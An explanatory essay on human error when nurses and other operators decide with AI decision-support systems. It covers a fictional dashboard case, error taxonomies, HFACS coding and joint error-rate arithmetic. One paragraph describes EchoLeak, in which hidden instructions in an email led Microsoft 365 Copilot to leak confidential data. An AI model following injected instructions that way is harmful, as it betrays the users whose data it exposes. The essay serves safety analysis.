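# Human Error in Teams of People and AI Decision-Support Systems

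## What human error means when a person decides with an AI system

Human error is the failure of a planned action to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied it mainly where it can kill people, such as in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. People in those places now often make decisions with software that predicts what will happen or recommends what to do. When such a decision turns out wrong, the person may have misjudged, the software may have produced a wrong output, or designers or managers may have combined the two badly. All three can happen at once, which makes it hard to say what "error" refers to.

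A *decision-support system* gives a person a prediction, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. A system that acts by itself, such as a car's automatic emergency brake, carries out its own output. One example of decision support is an early-warning module described in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a study of nurses at a 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania. The module has run inside the hospital's electronic health record since September 2024. It continuously scores adult inpatients for signs of deterioration and sends prioritised alerts to the ward's nursing station, but it does not prescribe treatment.

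In practice, the boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. A system that filters alarms limits what the operator can decide, because the operator cannot respond to an alarm that the system hides, even though every decision is formally the operator's.

A *joint team* is the person or people and the AI system, treated as one unit whose performance is judged as a whole. The word "team" marks a choice about what to measure and does not imply that the software is a colleague. Dane Morey, who studies such systems at Ohio State University, defends that choice in the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), arguing that no algorithm is perfect, so the people and the AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs badly. A hospital that tests only the algorithm learns how often its output is wrong, but not how a tired nurse responds to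 a wrong output.

### The nurse and the dashboard

The following case is fictional, adapted from one that Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) sketched in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

A nurse is working the night shift on the surgical ward of an understaffed hospital. Alarms have been going off all night, most of them false. A dashboard rates each patient's risk from their vital signs so that the nurse can tell which alarms matter. It rates one patient "low risk" and gives no reasons. The nurse reads the label and moves on to other patients, and minutes later the patient collapses. The patient's heart rate had been climbing slowly for several hours. The readings were in the chart, but the algorithm had not flagged the trend.

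In the original, an alarm sounds because the patient's oxygen has plunged, and the nurse stabilises the patient. This version ends worse because people rarely ask whose error it was until someone has been harmed.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, supplied much of the vocabulary that regulators and hospitals use for error. *To Err is Human* (2000), an American report on health care safety by the Institute of Medicine, follows Reason's definition, under which a person makes an error when the thoughts or actions they planned do not produce the result they wanted, and chance is not the reason. An involuntary movement is not an error under this definition because it isn't part of a plan. Engineers, by contrast, call a program's output an error when it departs from the truth, regardless of what anyone intended.

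A *slip* is an error in carrying out a correct plan, as when someone who wants toast switches on the kettle. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, as when someone goes out and forgets to take the letter they meant to post. Both examples come from Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*.

In a *mistake*, a person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, a driver takes the motorway because she thinks it is the quickest way to the airport, not knowing that roadworks have closed it. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, as when the same driver, now late, breaks the speed limit. Guidance on managing human failure from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes violations as usually well-meant and rarely malicious. People commit them to get the job done, often because the task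 or equipment is poorly suited to the job.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. HSE advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen to well-trained people doing familiar work without much thought. Better design can make them less likely. HSE traces mistakes to situations that are new or that the person has not been prepared for, and for these it recommends training based on good procedures. It also warns that some errors do not fit a single category, which is quite relevant when an AI system has supplied part of the judgement.

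The severity of an outcome is a poor guide to the kind of error that caused it. In the summer of 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason groups this error with everyday absent-mindedness because a strong habit took over while the driver's attention was elsewhere. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to infer a monumental blunder from a fatal result.

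### The sharp end and the blunt end

Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations describe what somebody did. Reason also asked how far back a failure began. An *active failure* is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the process, and its effects follow almost at once. A *latent failure* is a weakness in design, training or organisation that lies dormant until other factors combine with it. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) gives understaffing, fatigue and untrustworthy alarms as examples. He calls them latent "conditions" and notes that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. A manager can make a defensible choice about staffing or equipment that still makes an error on the ward more likely.

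Safety researchers call the people who work directly on the process the *sharp end*, and those who design, equip and manage that work the *blunt end*. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods place nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists at the sharp end of medicine, and managers and system architects at the blunt end, where they affect safety through the resources and constraints they pass down. The developers of the nurse's dashboard also belong at the blunt end, along with the managers who bought it and whoever decided what counts as "low risk".

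The Institute of Medicine describes a case involving an older kind of machine. Before a heart procedure, a nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three infusion devices, which feed drugs into a vein at a programmed rate. One was a slightly different model from those she had used before. The anaesthetist usually checked the set-up, but he was running late from another operation, so he glanced at it and accepted her report. When the patient's blood pressure rose during surgery, he started a second device. While sorting out closed clamps, he found that one drug had been flowing freely into the patient. The patient recovered from the overdose.

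Two weeks later a hospital committee reviewed the case and could not establish what had happened. Staff had thrown away the tubing, and the pump worked when engineers tested it. The anaesthetist was convinced that the nurse had inserted the tubing wrongly, while the nurse thought the anaesthetist had not checked the devices properly. Neither knew whether a pump could have a mechanism to stop free flow.

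The Institute of Medicine counts the free flow as the active error. This is an odd choice, because free flow is a physical event and the committee never found out whose action, if anyone's, caused it. The latent failures are easier to identify. Three devices ran in parallel, each with many setup steps. The nurse and the anaesthetist had no standard shared checklist, the operating schedule may have left the anaesthetist too little time, and the hospital may not have trained new staff well enough. Retraining the nurse, which the Institute describes as the typical response, would have left all of this in place.

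Latent failures often go unnoticed because people get used to a bad design and learn to work around it. They can also exist long before an accident. According to the Institute, analysts traced those behind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant back two years. On the nurse's ward, the latent failures may include thin staffing, frequent false alarms and an algorithm that does poorly with slow trends, each of which could have been there for months without harming anyone.

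### Attention, reliance and opacity

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on. It involves perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The night nurse could have lost it at any of these steps. A nurse who never looked at the heart-rate readings would not have perceived the trend, while one who looked and saw only a slightly fast pulse would have perceived it without understanding it. The record of the night might look the same in both cases, which is one reason it is hard to work out afterwards where a person's thinking went wrong.

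A *mental model* is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and when it fails, and it need not be technical. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a participant said that clinicians don't need to know the code behind an algorithm, but do need to know what kind of data it was trained on and what it can and cannot do. A nurse who knew only that the dashboard was usually right would have had a reason not to open the chart. Also knowing that the dashboard was poor at slow changes would have given the nurse a reason to open it.

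*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is following wrong advice, or an *omission error*, which is missing something because the machine did not flag it. HSE uses "commission" and "omission" more broadly, for doing the wrong thing and for leaving out a step, whether or not a machine has given advice. The narrower sense is the relevant one for decision support, and the nurse's case fits both of its definitions. The nurse followed the wrong advice, "low risk", and also missed a problem because the system gave no warning of it. Which description applies depends partly on how the designer chose to present the system's output on the screen.

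*Complacency* means checking a machine less than its failures warrant, a standard that is hard to apply. A nurse who reread the full chart behind every "low risk" label would gain almost nothing from the labels, so the system is meant to let nurses accept some of them unchecked. To call the night nurse complacent, a reviewer would need to know how often the label had been wrong before and how much time a check would have taken from other patients. It would also matter whether the nurse could have known either.

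*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe how a decision compared with the correct answer, whereas automation bias is a tendency that takes many decisions to establish. The night nurse over-relied on the dashboard, but one night doesn't show that the nurse was biased. Under-reliance is also a risk on the same ward because, as Reason points out, false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems. A nurse who has answered a dozen false alarms may well ignore a real one.

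*Opacity* is the condition in which users cannot see or follow how a machine reached its output, even if they can see the data. The patient's heart rate was in the chart, but the nurse could not see whether the algorithm had taken the hours of rising readings into account, and so could not tell where the rating might be wrong. Opacity also depends on the user. The dashboard's developers might be able to trace the rating step by step, but that would not help a nurse who sees only two words on a screen.

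### What the label picks out

After the collapse, the hospital will want a cause and could easily settle on "human error", because the nurse was the last person who could have opened the chart and did not. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* reports an estimate that people's actions or omissions contribute, at least in part, to up to 80% of accidents. HSE finds this unsurprising because people are involved in every stage of an organisation's life, from design to demolition. Although the figure seems to support blaming the nurse, the hospital can learn very little about the nurse from a category that also includes the developer and the purchasing manager.

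Hindsight makes the verdict that the nurse erred look stronger than it is. Reviewers who know that the patient collapsed can easily spot the rising heart rate on the chart, but during the night it was one trace among those of many patients, shown under a reassuring label. A better test is whether another competent nurse with the same screen and workload would have done the same. British railway studies cited by Reason found that a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal. This suggests that the position and visibility of those signals mattered more than driver carelessness. Similarly, if most nurses would have moved on, reviewers should look for the causes in the ward and the dashboard.

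Some researchers would stop using "human error" as an explanation. Woods and colleagues, in *Behind Human Error*, argue that the label is a social and psychological judgement, made after the event, that singles out one of several interacting contributors. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, observe that people who blame erratic individuals then call for retraining, stricter procedures and automation. The nurse's dashboard could easily have been introduced as a remedy for an earlier "human error".

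There is still a case for holding individuals responsible. Reason, who did as much as anyone to move attention away from individuals, accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious and that people in dangerous work owe others a duty of care. Any account of error must distinguish a nurse who opened no charts all night from one who skipped a single chart because of a label. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of bedside AI in nursing, recommends that hospitals ensure nurses are not *solely* accountable for a system's limitations, but leaves open how accountable they should be.

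The nurse in the invented case acted on a wrong rating, could not see how the dashboard had reached it, and had little time to check. Does "human error" here refer to something about the nurse that a hospital could find and correct, or only to the point at which the reviewers stopped investigating?

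## How error frameworks classify a failure shared by person and machine

Reviewers of the night nurse's case will probably have to assign it to a category. Hospitals, airlines and armed forces count errors by type to decide what to fix. Most of their categories classify human actions and date from before machines gave advice on matters of judgement, so a wrong rating from a dashboard fits them awkwardly.

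### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, proposed in 1983 that people control their actions at three levels. *Framing Automation and Human Error*, by van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), describes these levels step by step.

In *skill-based* behaviour, a person responds to signals with practised movements that need little conscious thought, as when a nurse silences a pump while talking to a colleague. In *rule-based* behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation from a sign and takes the action that goes with it, such as calling the doctor when blood pressure falls below a set value. *Knowledge-based* behaviour begins when no ready rule fits. The person has to interpret the information using an understanding of how things work, compare the situation with the goal, and devise a plan, which they then carry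 out using rules and skills.

The same information can work at different levels. A heart rate of 105, read as a sign, may lie below the alarm limit and call for no action. But a nurse who knows that the patient's heart rate was 75 five hours ago, and who thinks about what could raise it after surgery, might suspect bleeding or infection.

Reason used these levels to sort errors. Slips and lapses are skill-based errors, as when the Welsh bus driver drove under the low bridge out of habit. Mistakes belong to the other two levels. In a *rule-based mistake*, the person applies a good rule in a situation it doesn't suit, or applies a bad rule. The driver who took the motorway closed by roadworks applied a rule that worked on every other day. In a *knowledge-based mistake*, the person reasons the problem through but gets it wrong, because their picture of the situation is incomplete or there is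 too much to keep in mind. The two kinds of mistake also need different remedies. A clearer warning about the roadworks would have prevented the driver's mistake, whereas someone facing a problem with no known rule needs time and good information.

### Errors of situation awareness

Mica Endsley developed another way of sorting errors, based on the three levels of situation awareness. A Level 1 error is a failure of perception. The information may have been unavailable or hard to make out, or the person may have failed to look at it, misread it, or forgotten it. A Level 2 error is a failure of understanding, often because of a wrong mental model. A Level 3 error is a failure to project what will happen next. When Jones and Endsley applied the scheme to pilots' incident reports in 1996, most of the errors were at Level 1.

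This scheme identifies the point at which someone lost track of the situation, which Reason's types do not. It also accounts for the display's role, because a screen that never showed a fact and an operator who never looked at it are different Level 1 errors with different remedies.

### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) after finding some form of human error behind about 80% of flight accidents in the US Navy and Marine Corps. They turned Reason's active and latent failures into a checklist for investigators, with 19 categories in four tiers.

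| Tier | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
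| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

An investigator starts at the top with what the person did and works down towards the people who trained, supervised and equipped them. The categories are broad, so some users have added finer codes beneath them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) keeps the four tiers, rearranges the categories and contains roughly a hundred specific codes. Investigators reconstruct the events and map causes and effects before choosing codes. They may choose as many codes as the evidence supports, but must write a statement tying each one to that evidence. The instructions suggest that an investigator who can't write the statement should probably drop the code.

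### Coding the night nurse

The table shows a plausible way to code the night nurse's case in each scheme, assuming the nurse read the label correctly and did not open the chart.

| Framework | The nurse | The dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's levels | Rule-based behaviour: the label was a sign for a familiar action, moving on | No place, because the levels describe people |
| Reason's error types | Rule-based mistake: a sound rule ("low-risk patients can wait") in a case it did not suit | Latent failure in design or purchasing |
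| Endsley's levels | Level 1 error: the nurse did not perceive the heart-rate trend | One reason why the trend was easy to miss |
| HFACS version 8.0 | Inadequate real-time risk assessment (AE201), with inattention (PC101) or task saturation (PC103) as preconditions | Automated system created a hazardous condition (PE205); behind it, unsuitable equipment (OR004) and organisational over-confidence in equipment (OC003) |

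Each row contains something doubtful. Calling the nurse's action a rule-based mistake suggests that the nurse misjudged whether the rule applied. In fact, the nurse correctly saw that the low-risk label required by the rule was present, but the label was wrong. Reviewers can still say that a competent nurse would have checked the chart for contrary evidence, but that relies on a standard of good nursing, which Reason's error types do not supply.

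Endsley's levels are hard to apply for a different reason. Her first level concerns facts such as a heart rate, but the dashboard's "low risk" is already an interpretation of many facts (Level 2) and partly a forecast (Level 3). The nurse only has to perceive it, and can therefore read the screen correctly while knowing almost nothing about the patient. One reviewer might record a Level 1 error because the nurse never saw the trend, while another might record a Level 3 error because the nurse, told that the patient was stable, did not foresee the collapse.

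In HFACS version 8.0, the code for misreading an instrument (AE108) applies only when the instrument is accurate, and the code for ignoring a warning (AE205) applies only when there was a warning. That leaves AE201 for a nurse who follows inaccurate software that gave no warning. AE201 covers choosing the wrong course through inexperience, faulty logic, poor judgement or insufficient information. It does not separate poor reasoning from sound reasoning based on bad information, which is the distinction that matters most to a hospital choosing between retraining its nurses and replacing its software.

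The machine's error fits loosely under code PE205, which covers cases in which the design, function, reliability, symbols or logic of an automated system harmed someone's performance. The code does not distinguish a confusing icon from a wrong risk rating. It is also a precondition for a person's unsafe act, so the machine's error counts only through its effect on the nurse. The definition of inattention separately includes over-reliance on automation, along with boredom and a false sense of security, but a nurse who attended carefully to the wrong label was not inattentive in any ordinary sense.

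The U.S. Department of Defense makes this worse by telling investigators that every unsafe act will include at least one *individual* precondition. If they take this literally, investigators who conclude that any nurse would have done the same must still find something wrong with this one. A later passage requires only a precondition of some kind, and the dashboard could count as one.

HFACS better captures the organisational causes of a failure, known as the blunt end. An investigator who uses any code for the technological environment must also consider which organisational codes apply, such as those for buying unsuitable equipment or for poor programme management. Understaffing has codes at both the supervisory and organisational levels, and alarm fatigue falls under a code for warning systems (PE202). A full coding of the case would assign more codes to the hospital than to the nurse.

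### Whether coders agree

With this much room for judgement, two investigators could code the same night differently. Research on how consistently people apply HFACS is mixed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed the published studies in 2015 and judged agreement to be generally acceptable, though Wiegmann and Shappell had designed the system. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) had air traffic controllers code incidents with an Australian military version and found agreement too low to rely on. O'Connor (2008) tested an earlier Defense Department version with naval aviators and found poor agreement on many of the finest codes. Coders seem to agree more readily on the tier than on the exact code, which is a problem because investigators need the exact code to identify a remedy.

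Percentage agreement can mislead because coders agree on some cases by chance. Suppose two coders each label 90% of unsafe acts "error" and 10% "violation". If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If these two coders actually agreed on 90% of cases, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

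The U.S. Department of Defense advises investigators to deselect contentious codes and keep those that best support the causes they have identified and the corrective action required. This may increase agreement among coders, but it could also remove whatever was hard to classify, as shared failures of people and AI systems often are.

### Estimating error in advance

The schemes so far sort failures after they happen. Engineers who assess nuclear plants also use *human reliability analysis* to estimate beforehand how often people will fail. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) name two established methods, THERP and CREAM, in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*. Gertman and colleagues set out a simpler one, SPAR-H, in a 2005 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

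In SPAR-H, the analyst begins with a *nominal error probability*, the chance of failure under ordinary conditions. It is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight *performance-shaping factors*: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary conditions and higher for most bad ones:

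error probability = nominal probability × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

The method was developed for control rooms, so a hospital example can only illustrate the arithmetic. Spotting a deteriorating patient from the charts counts as diagnosis, which has a nominal error probability of 0.01. High stress multiplies it by 2 and poor ergonomics by 10. If all other factors are nominal, the result is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.20, or one failure in five. When three or more factors are worse than nominal, the analyst applies a correction that keeps the result below 1.

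This calculation would count a wrong dashboard under ergonomics, where missing or misleading instruments carry a multiplier of 50 for diagnosis. The same multiplier applies to every misleading display, whether staff believe it or stopped looking at it long ago. The multipliers also rest partly on expert opinion. Xiao and colleagues list scarce data and continuing dependence on expert judgement among the main limitations of the field.

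### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

The more serious problem arises when an analyst counts the AI system as a second safeguard. In an invented example, the system misjudges 5% of patients, and nurses working without it misjudge 20%. If the two fail independently, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of cases, which makes the team look very safe.

But the nurse sees the system's answer before deciding, so the joint failure rate depends on how often nurses accept wrong advice. If they accept 80% of the wrong advice, the joint failure rate is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, or 400 patients in 10,000. The 20% figure doesn't apply here because it described nurses who had no advice to follow.

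The 4% leaves out the cases in which the advice was right and the nurse rejected it. For a yes-or-no decision, the team's full error rate is:

*ea* + (1 − *e*)*r*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *a* is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and *r* is the share of right advice that they reject. In the example, the nurses fix 100 of the system's 500 errors. If they reject more than 100 of its 9,500 correct recommendations, a little over 1%, the team makes more errors than the system would alone. If they reject 2%, the team's error rate is 5.9%, which is still much better than the nurses' unaided 20% but worse than the system's 5%.

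The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a hospital would not. An unnecessary check takes a few minutes, while a missed deterioration may kill the patient, so a team with a 5.9% error rate could still be safer.

A person and a machine can also both be wrong without any deference, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one patient in ten is a hard case. The system is wrong on half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, so its overall error rate is still 5%. Nurses who never see its output are wrong on 65% of the hard cases and 15% of the easy ones, so their overall error rate is still 20%. Even if the two fail independently within the hard cases, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.65 = 3.25% of all cases, more than three times the first estimate. Hiding the advice until the nurse had made a judgement would reduce deference but not this overlap.

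SPAR-H includes formulas, taken from THERP, for the probability that a second human action fails after a first has failed. If the second action alone has an error probability *P*, "high" dependence raises it to (1 + *P*)/2. In the nurse example, where *P* is 0.20, that gives 0.60 and a joint failure rate of 3%. "Complete" dependence gives 1 and a joint rate of 5%. The example's invented figure of 80% lies between these two probabilities. But analysts choose the level of dependence from factors such as whether the same crew performs both actions and how close together in time they are. These factors are of little use for judging how persuasive a risk label is. For a joint team, it is better to measure how often people accept wrong advice than to infer it from a table.

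### Classifications that start from the machine

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson gave machine failures their own categories. As van Paassen and colleagues summarise the scheme, it separates *elementary* failures of a single component, *systemic* failures in how equipment, logic and functions interact, and failures in the interaction between people and automation. Human and organisational slips form a fourth category. The scheme sorts failures by their visible symptoms, which helps in designing training exercises because trainers have to stage symptoms for trainees to deal with.

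Van Paassen and colleagues wanted a companion scheme based on mechanisms, so they applied Rasmussen's levels to the machine. They matched sensors and motors to skills, and logic of the form "if these conditions hold, start this program" to rules. They found nothing in current automation that matched knowledge-based reasoning.

The main example van Paassen and colleagues use is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates a stall. In its original form, it acted when the measured angle of the wing to the airflow was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. They imagine a person watching that sensor on the two flights that crashed. The sensor indicated a stall from the start, yet the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who knows how aircraft fly would conclude that the sensor had failed, but the automation had no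 step for reaching that conclusion.

They arrive at four classes of failure:

- *Basic* failures are faults in sensors, hardware or power supply.
- *Design* failures occur when equipment works as designed but in circumstances the designers did not foresee, or towards a goal the user does not share.
- *Coordination* failures occur when people cannot observe, understand or control what the automation is doing.
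- *Systemic* failures come from the interplay of several automated functions, the people and the environment.

The nurse's dashboard fits this scheme quite well. Its poor handling of slow trends is a design failure, the missing reasons are a coordination failure, and a night of competing alarms is arguably a systemic failure. Under the scheme, success also requires more than accuracy, since operators must have a real possibility of controlling the outcome. The nurse had the authority to open the chart but may not have had the time.

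The claim that machines lack a knowledge-based level, which came from a study of aircraft and car automation, is less secure than it was in 2024. Systems that use language models now write out reasoning steps before they act, and it is debatable whether those steps count as rule-based or knowledge-based behaviour in Rasmussen's framework.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) describe a method closer to decision support in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*. They model the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, orients, decides and acts, and look for failures wherever information passes between them. They check the machine's output for accuracy, persistent bias, variability, stability under small changes of input, handling of uncertainty, and robustness near the edge of the conditions the machine was designed for. They also check whether people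 use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

Larwood and colleagues use an invented example of a system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Unusual data or small changes in input make the recommendation change so often that controllers can't make sense of it in time. Some then ignore the system, while others follow recommendations they don't understand. So one machine fault can lead to both under-reliance and over-reliance, which would look like two unrelated problems in a list of the controllers' errors. On the nurse's ward, the same analysis would record a persistent bias (slow trends) and a failure to convey uncertainty. They offer the analysis as a design method and do not test whether different analysts would find the same failures.

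### Classifications for AI agents

AI agents fall partly outside decision support because they carry out tasks as well as giving advice. Research on their failures is still relevant here because it examines the machine in the detail that older schemes give only to people. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which cites HFACS as a model, sorts causes into three groups. *System factors* arise in development, for example from training data or the developer's standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, the tools and the information available. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's own failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

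The four cognitive errors resemble Endsley's levels, with an added step for action. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, choose a riskier way to collect card details, or leave out error handling. They stress that these errors describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. Reviewers who apply the scheme to the dashboard face the same uncertainty as they do with the nurse. The algorithm may have given no weight to the earlier heart rates, or it may have used them and rated the rise as harmless.

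Settling that would take evidence that hospitals seldom have. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, records of system changes and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access to them. They illustrate the difficulty of investigating without such evidence using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. An agent's written reasoning, where it exists, may help, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

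Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify what went wrong between the person and the agent. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents, screened 950 candidates and kept 695. From these they developed 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. One incident can have several modes. They define each mode by what a person could have known, seen, stopped or undone. For instance, they separate cases in which the user had no time to intervene from cases in which the user tried to stop the agent and could not.

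The failure mode closest to the night nurse's case is "failure goes undetected", in which nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people. Wang and colleagues found it in 152 incidents. In 114 of them the agent had little autonomy, and the error was usually in a finished output that looked just like a correct one. One such output was a consultancy report for the Australian government with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. Unlike any of the older schemes, this category can describe the nurse's situation without anyone first deciding whether the nurse or the dashboard was at fault.

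All 12 modes appeared at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. Of the 60 incidents in which people had no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that how an organisation deploys a model determines much of what users can do when it fails. They do not treat the counts as estimates of how common each failure is, since journalists choose which incidents to report. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so comparing low and high autonomy partly means comparing older and newer systems.

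Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed strongly on the failure modes, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.93. But both had worked on the definitions through more than sixteen rounds of revision. Hospital safety officers using the scheme for the first time might agree much less, as some HFACS coders did.

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, cover a longer period, from the first division of labour to an organisation's settled use of a system. They identify six clusters of risk in the literature, including miscalibrated trust, cognitive burden and the erosion of skills, and propose that one can lead to another. For example, a vague division of labour may encourage complacency, which later weakens situation awareness. These links are hypotheses, and the clusters are too broad for coding a single night's events. Reviewers could still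 use them to ask how the nurse's ward came to rely on its labels.

Such a history is hard to reconstruct from public records. Wang and colleagues note that neither repository records how many steps separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could have reversed the outcome. Failures that an organisation catches internally rarely appear in either repository. If the night nurse's patient had recovered, there would probably be no record of the wrong rating outside the hospital.

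## How hidden machine reasoning changes the analysis of error

The opacity of a system like the night nurse's dashboard can have several causes. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take over a list of three that Jenna Burrell published in 2016:

- *Secrecy.* A company or state agency knows how its system works but won't tell anyone else. A contract, a regulator or a court can sometimes force it to.
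- *Lack of training.* The workings are open to inspection, but the user doesn't have the technical knowledge to follow them.
- *Complexity.* The system has learned from so many examples, and has adjusted so many internal numbers, that nobody can follow how it gets from a patient's data to a rating. Its developers can print out every number and still be unable to explain the result.

These causes can overlap. If the vendor of the nurse's dashboard published the code, the nurse still could not read it, and a programmer who could might be unable to explain the rating. Reviewers need to know which causes apply before they recommend a remedy. If the dashboard simply added points for each abnormal reading using a secret formula, publishing the formula would let every nurse on the ward understand the rating.

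Automation was hard to follow long before machine learning. Pilots have misjudged which mode an autopilot was in because the display did not make it obvious. But those machines followed rules that engineers had written and somebody could look up. Boeing left the 737 MAX's MCAS function out of the pilots' manual, yet the conditions that originally triggered it could be stated in one sentence. A model trained on thousands of patient records may follow no rule that can be stated so briefly. This affects what users can know about the system, how much work it takes to check it, when they are at fault for believing it, and what investigators can find out after an error.

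### The user's mental model

A nurse who knows that a points score uses only the latest readings can work out that it will miss a slow rise, even if nobody on the ward has seen that happen. With a learned model, the nurse has no such rule to reason from and can only get a sense of when the system tends to be right. The clinician in the Jordanian interviews wanted something close to this when asking about training data and limits instead of code.

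That picture is hard to form from experience, because nurses often don't find out whether a rating was right, and rare failures take many cases to show up. If the dashboard has been right about 60 patients with slowly rising heart rates, it could still be wrong about one such patient in twenty. A system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 60 cases right (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

An overall accuracy figure can also mislead. In an invented example, the dashboard mislabels 5% of all patients. It mislabels half of those with slow trends, who make up 4% of the ward, but only about 3% of everyone else. A nurse who relies on the overall accuracy of 95% would trust the label far too much for a patient with a slow trend.

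Knowledge of a system's reliability can go out of date when the vendor updates the model, and it may not transfer between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

A nurse who did not know that the dashboard was weak on slow trends had a faulty mental model. To correct it, the nurse would have needed test results for different types of patient, which only the developer or the hospital could have produced. Reviewers should find out whether anyone had those results and whether they reached the ward. If nobody had them, the gap in the nurse's knowledge began as a latent failure.

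### The cost of checking

When a system's rules are visible, a user can check its advice by checking the inputs and a step or two of the reasoning, but when they are hidden, the user often has to make the whole judgement again and compare the answers. Suppose one "low risk" label in a hundred is wrong, and a full review of a chart takes six minutes. A nurse would spend an average of ten hours on reviews for each wrong label found. If the screen showed that the rating ignored trends, the nurse could catch errors caused by that omission with a 30-second look at each heart-rate graph, which would take 50 minutes for a hundred patients.

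A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *H* is the harm avoided and *c* is the cost of the check, in the same units as the harm. Opacity tends to raise *c* and lower *d*. It also makes it harder to tell which patients have a high *p*, so the nurse can't save the checks for them. This affects the charge of complacency. If each check is expensive and unlikely to find anything, a nurse can check very little without being complacent.

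Users can sometimes check an output easily even when the system's reasoning is hidden. If an opaque system marks a suspected fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the marked spot. But when a system forecasts that a patient will stay stable until morning, the clinician has nothing comparable to look at. Reviewers should estimate how much time and effort the user would have needed to check the particular output, rather than infer it from the type of software.

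### When accepting wrong advice is a mistake

If the rising heart rate was clearly visible and the nurse had a minute to look, moving on was arguably a mistake in Reason's sense. The case is weaker if the nurse could have found the trend only by neglecting other patients. If the chart had contained no warning sign that a competent nurse would recognise, moving on would have been the best decision available, and the plan's only flaw would have been the advice it relied on. Safety researchers who judge actions by what people knew at the time would agree.

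The nurse would still have over-relied on the dashboard, so a hospital's count of over-reliance cases can include blameless acts. In the actual case, the trend was in the chart, so opacity alone does not excuse the nurse, though it does explain why the nurse had no particular reason to check the chart.

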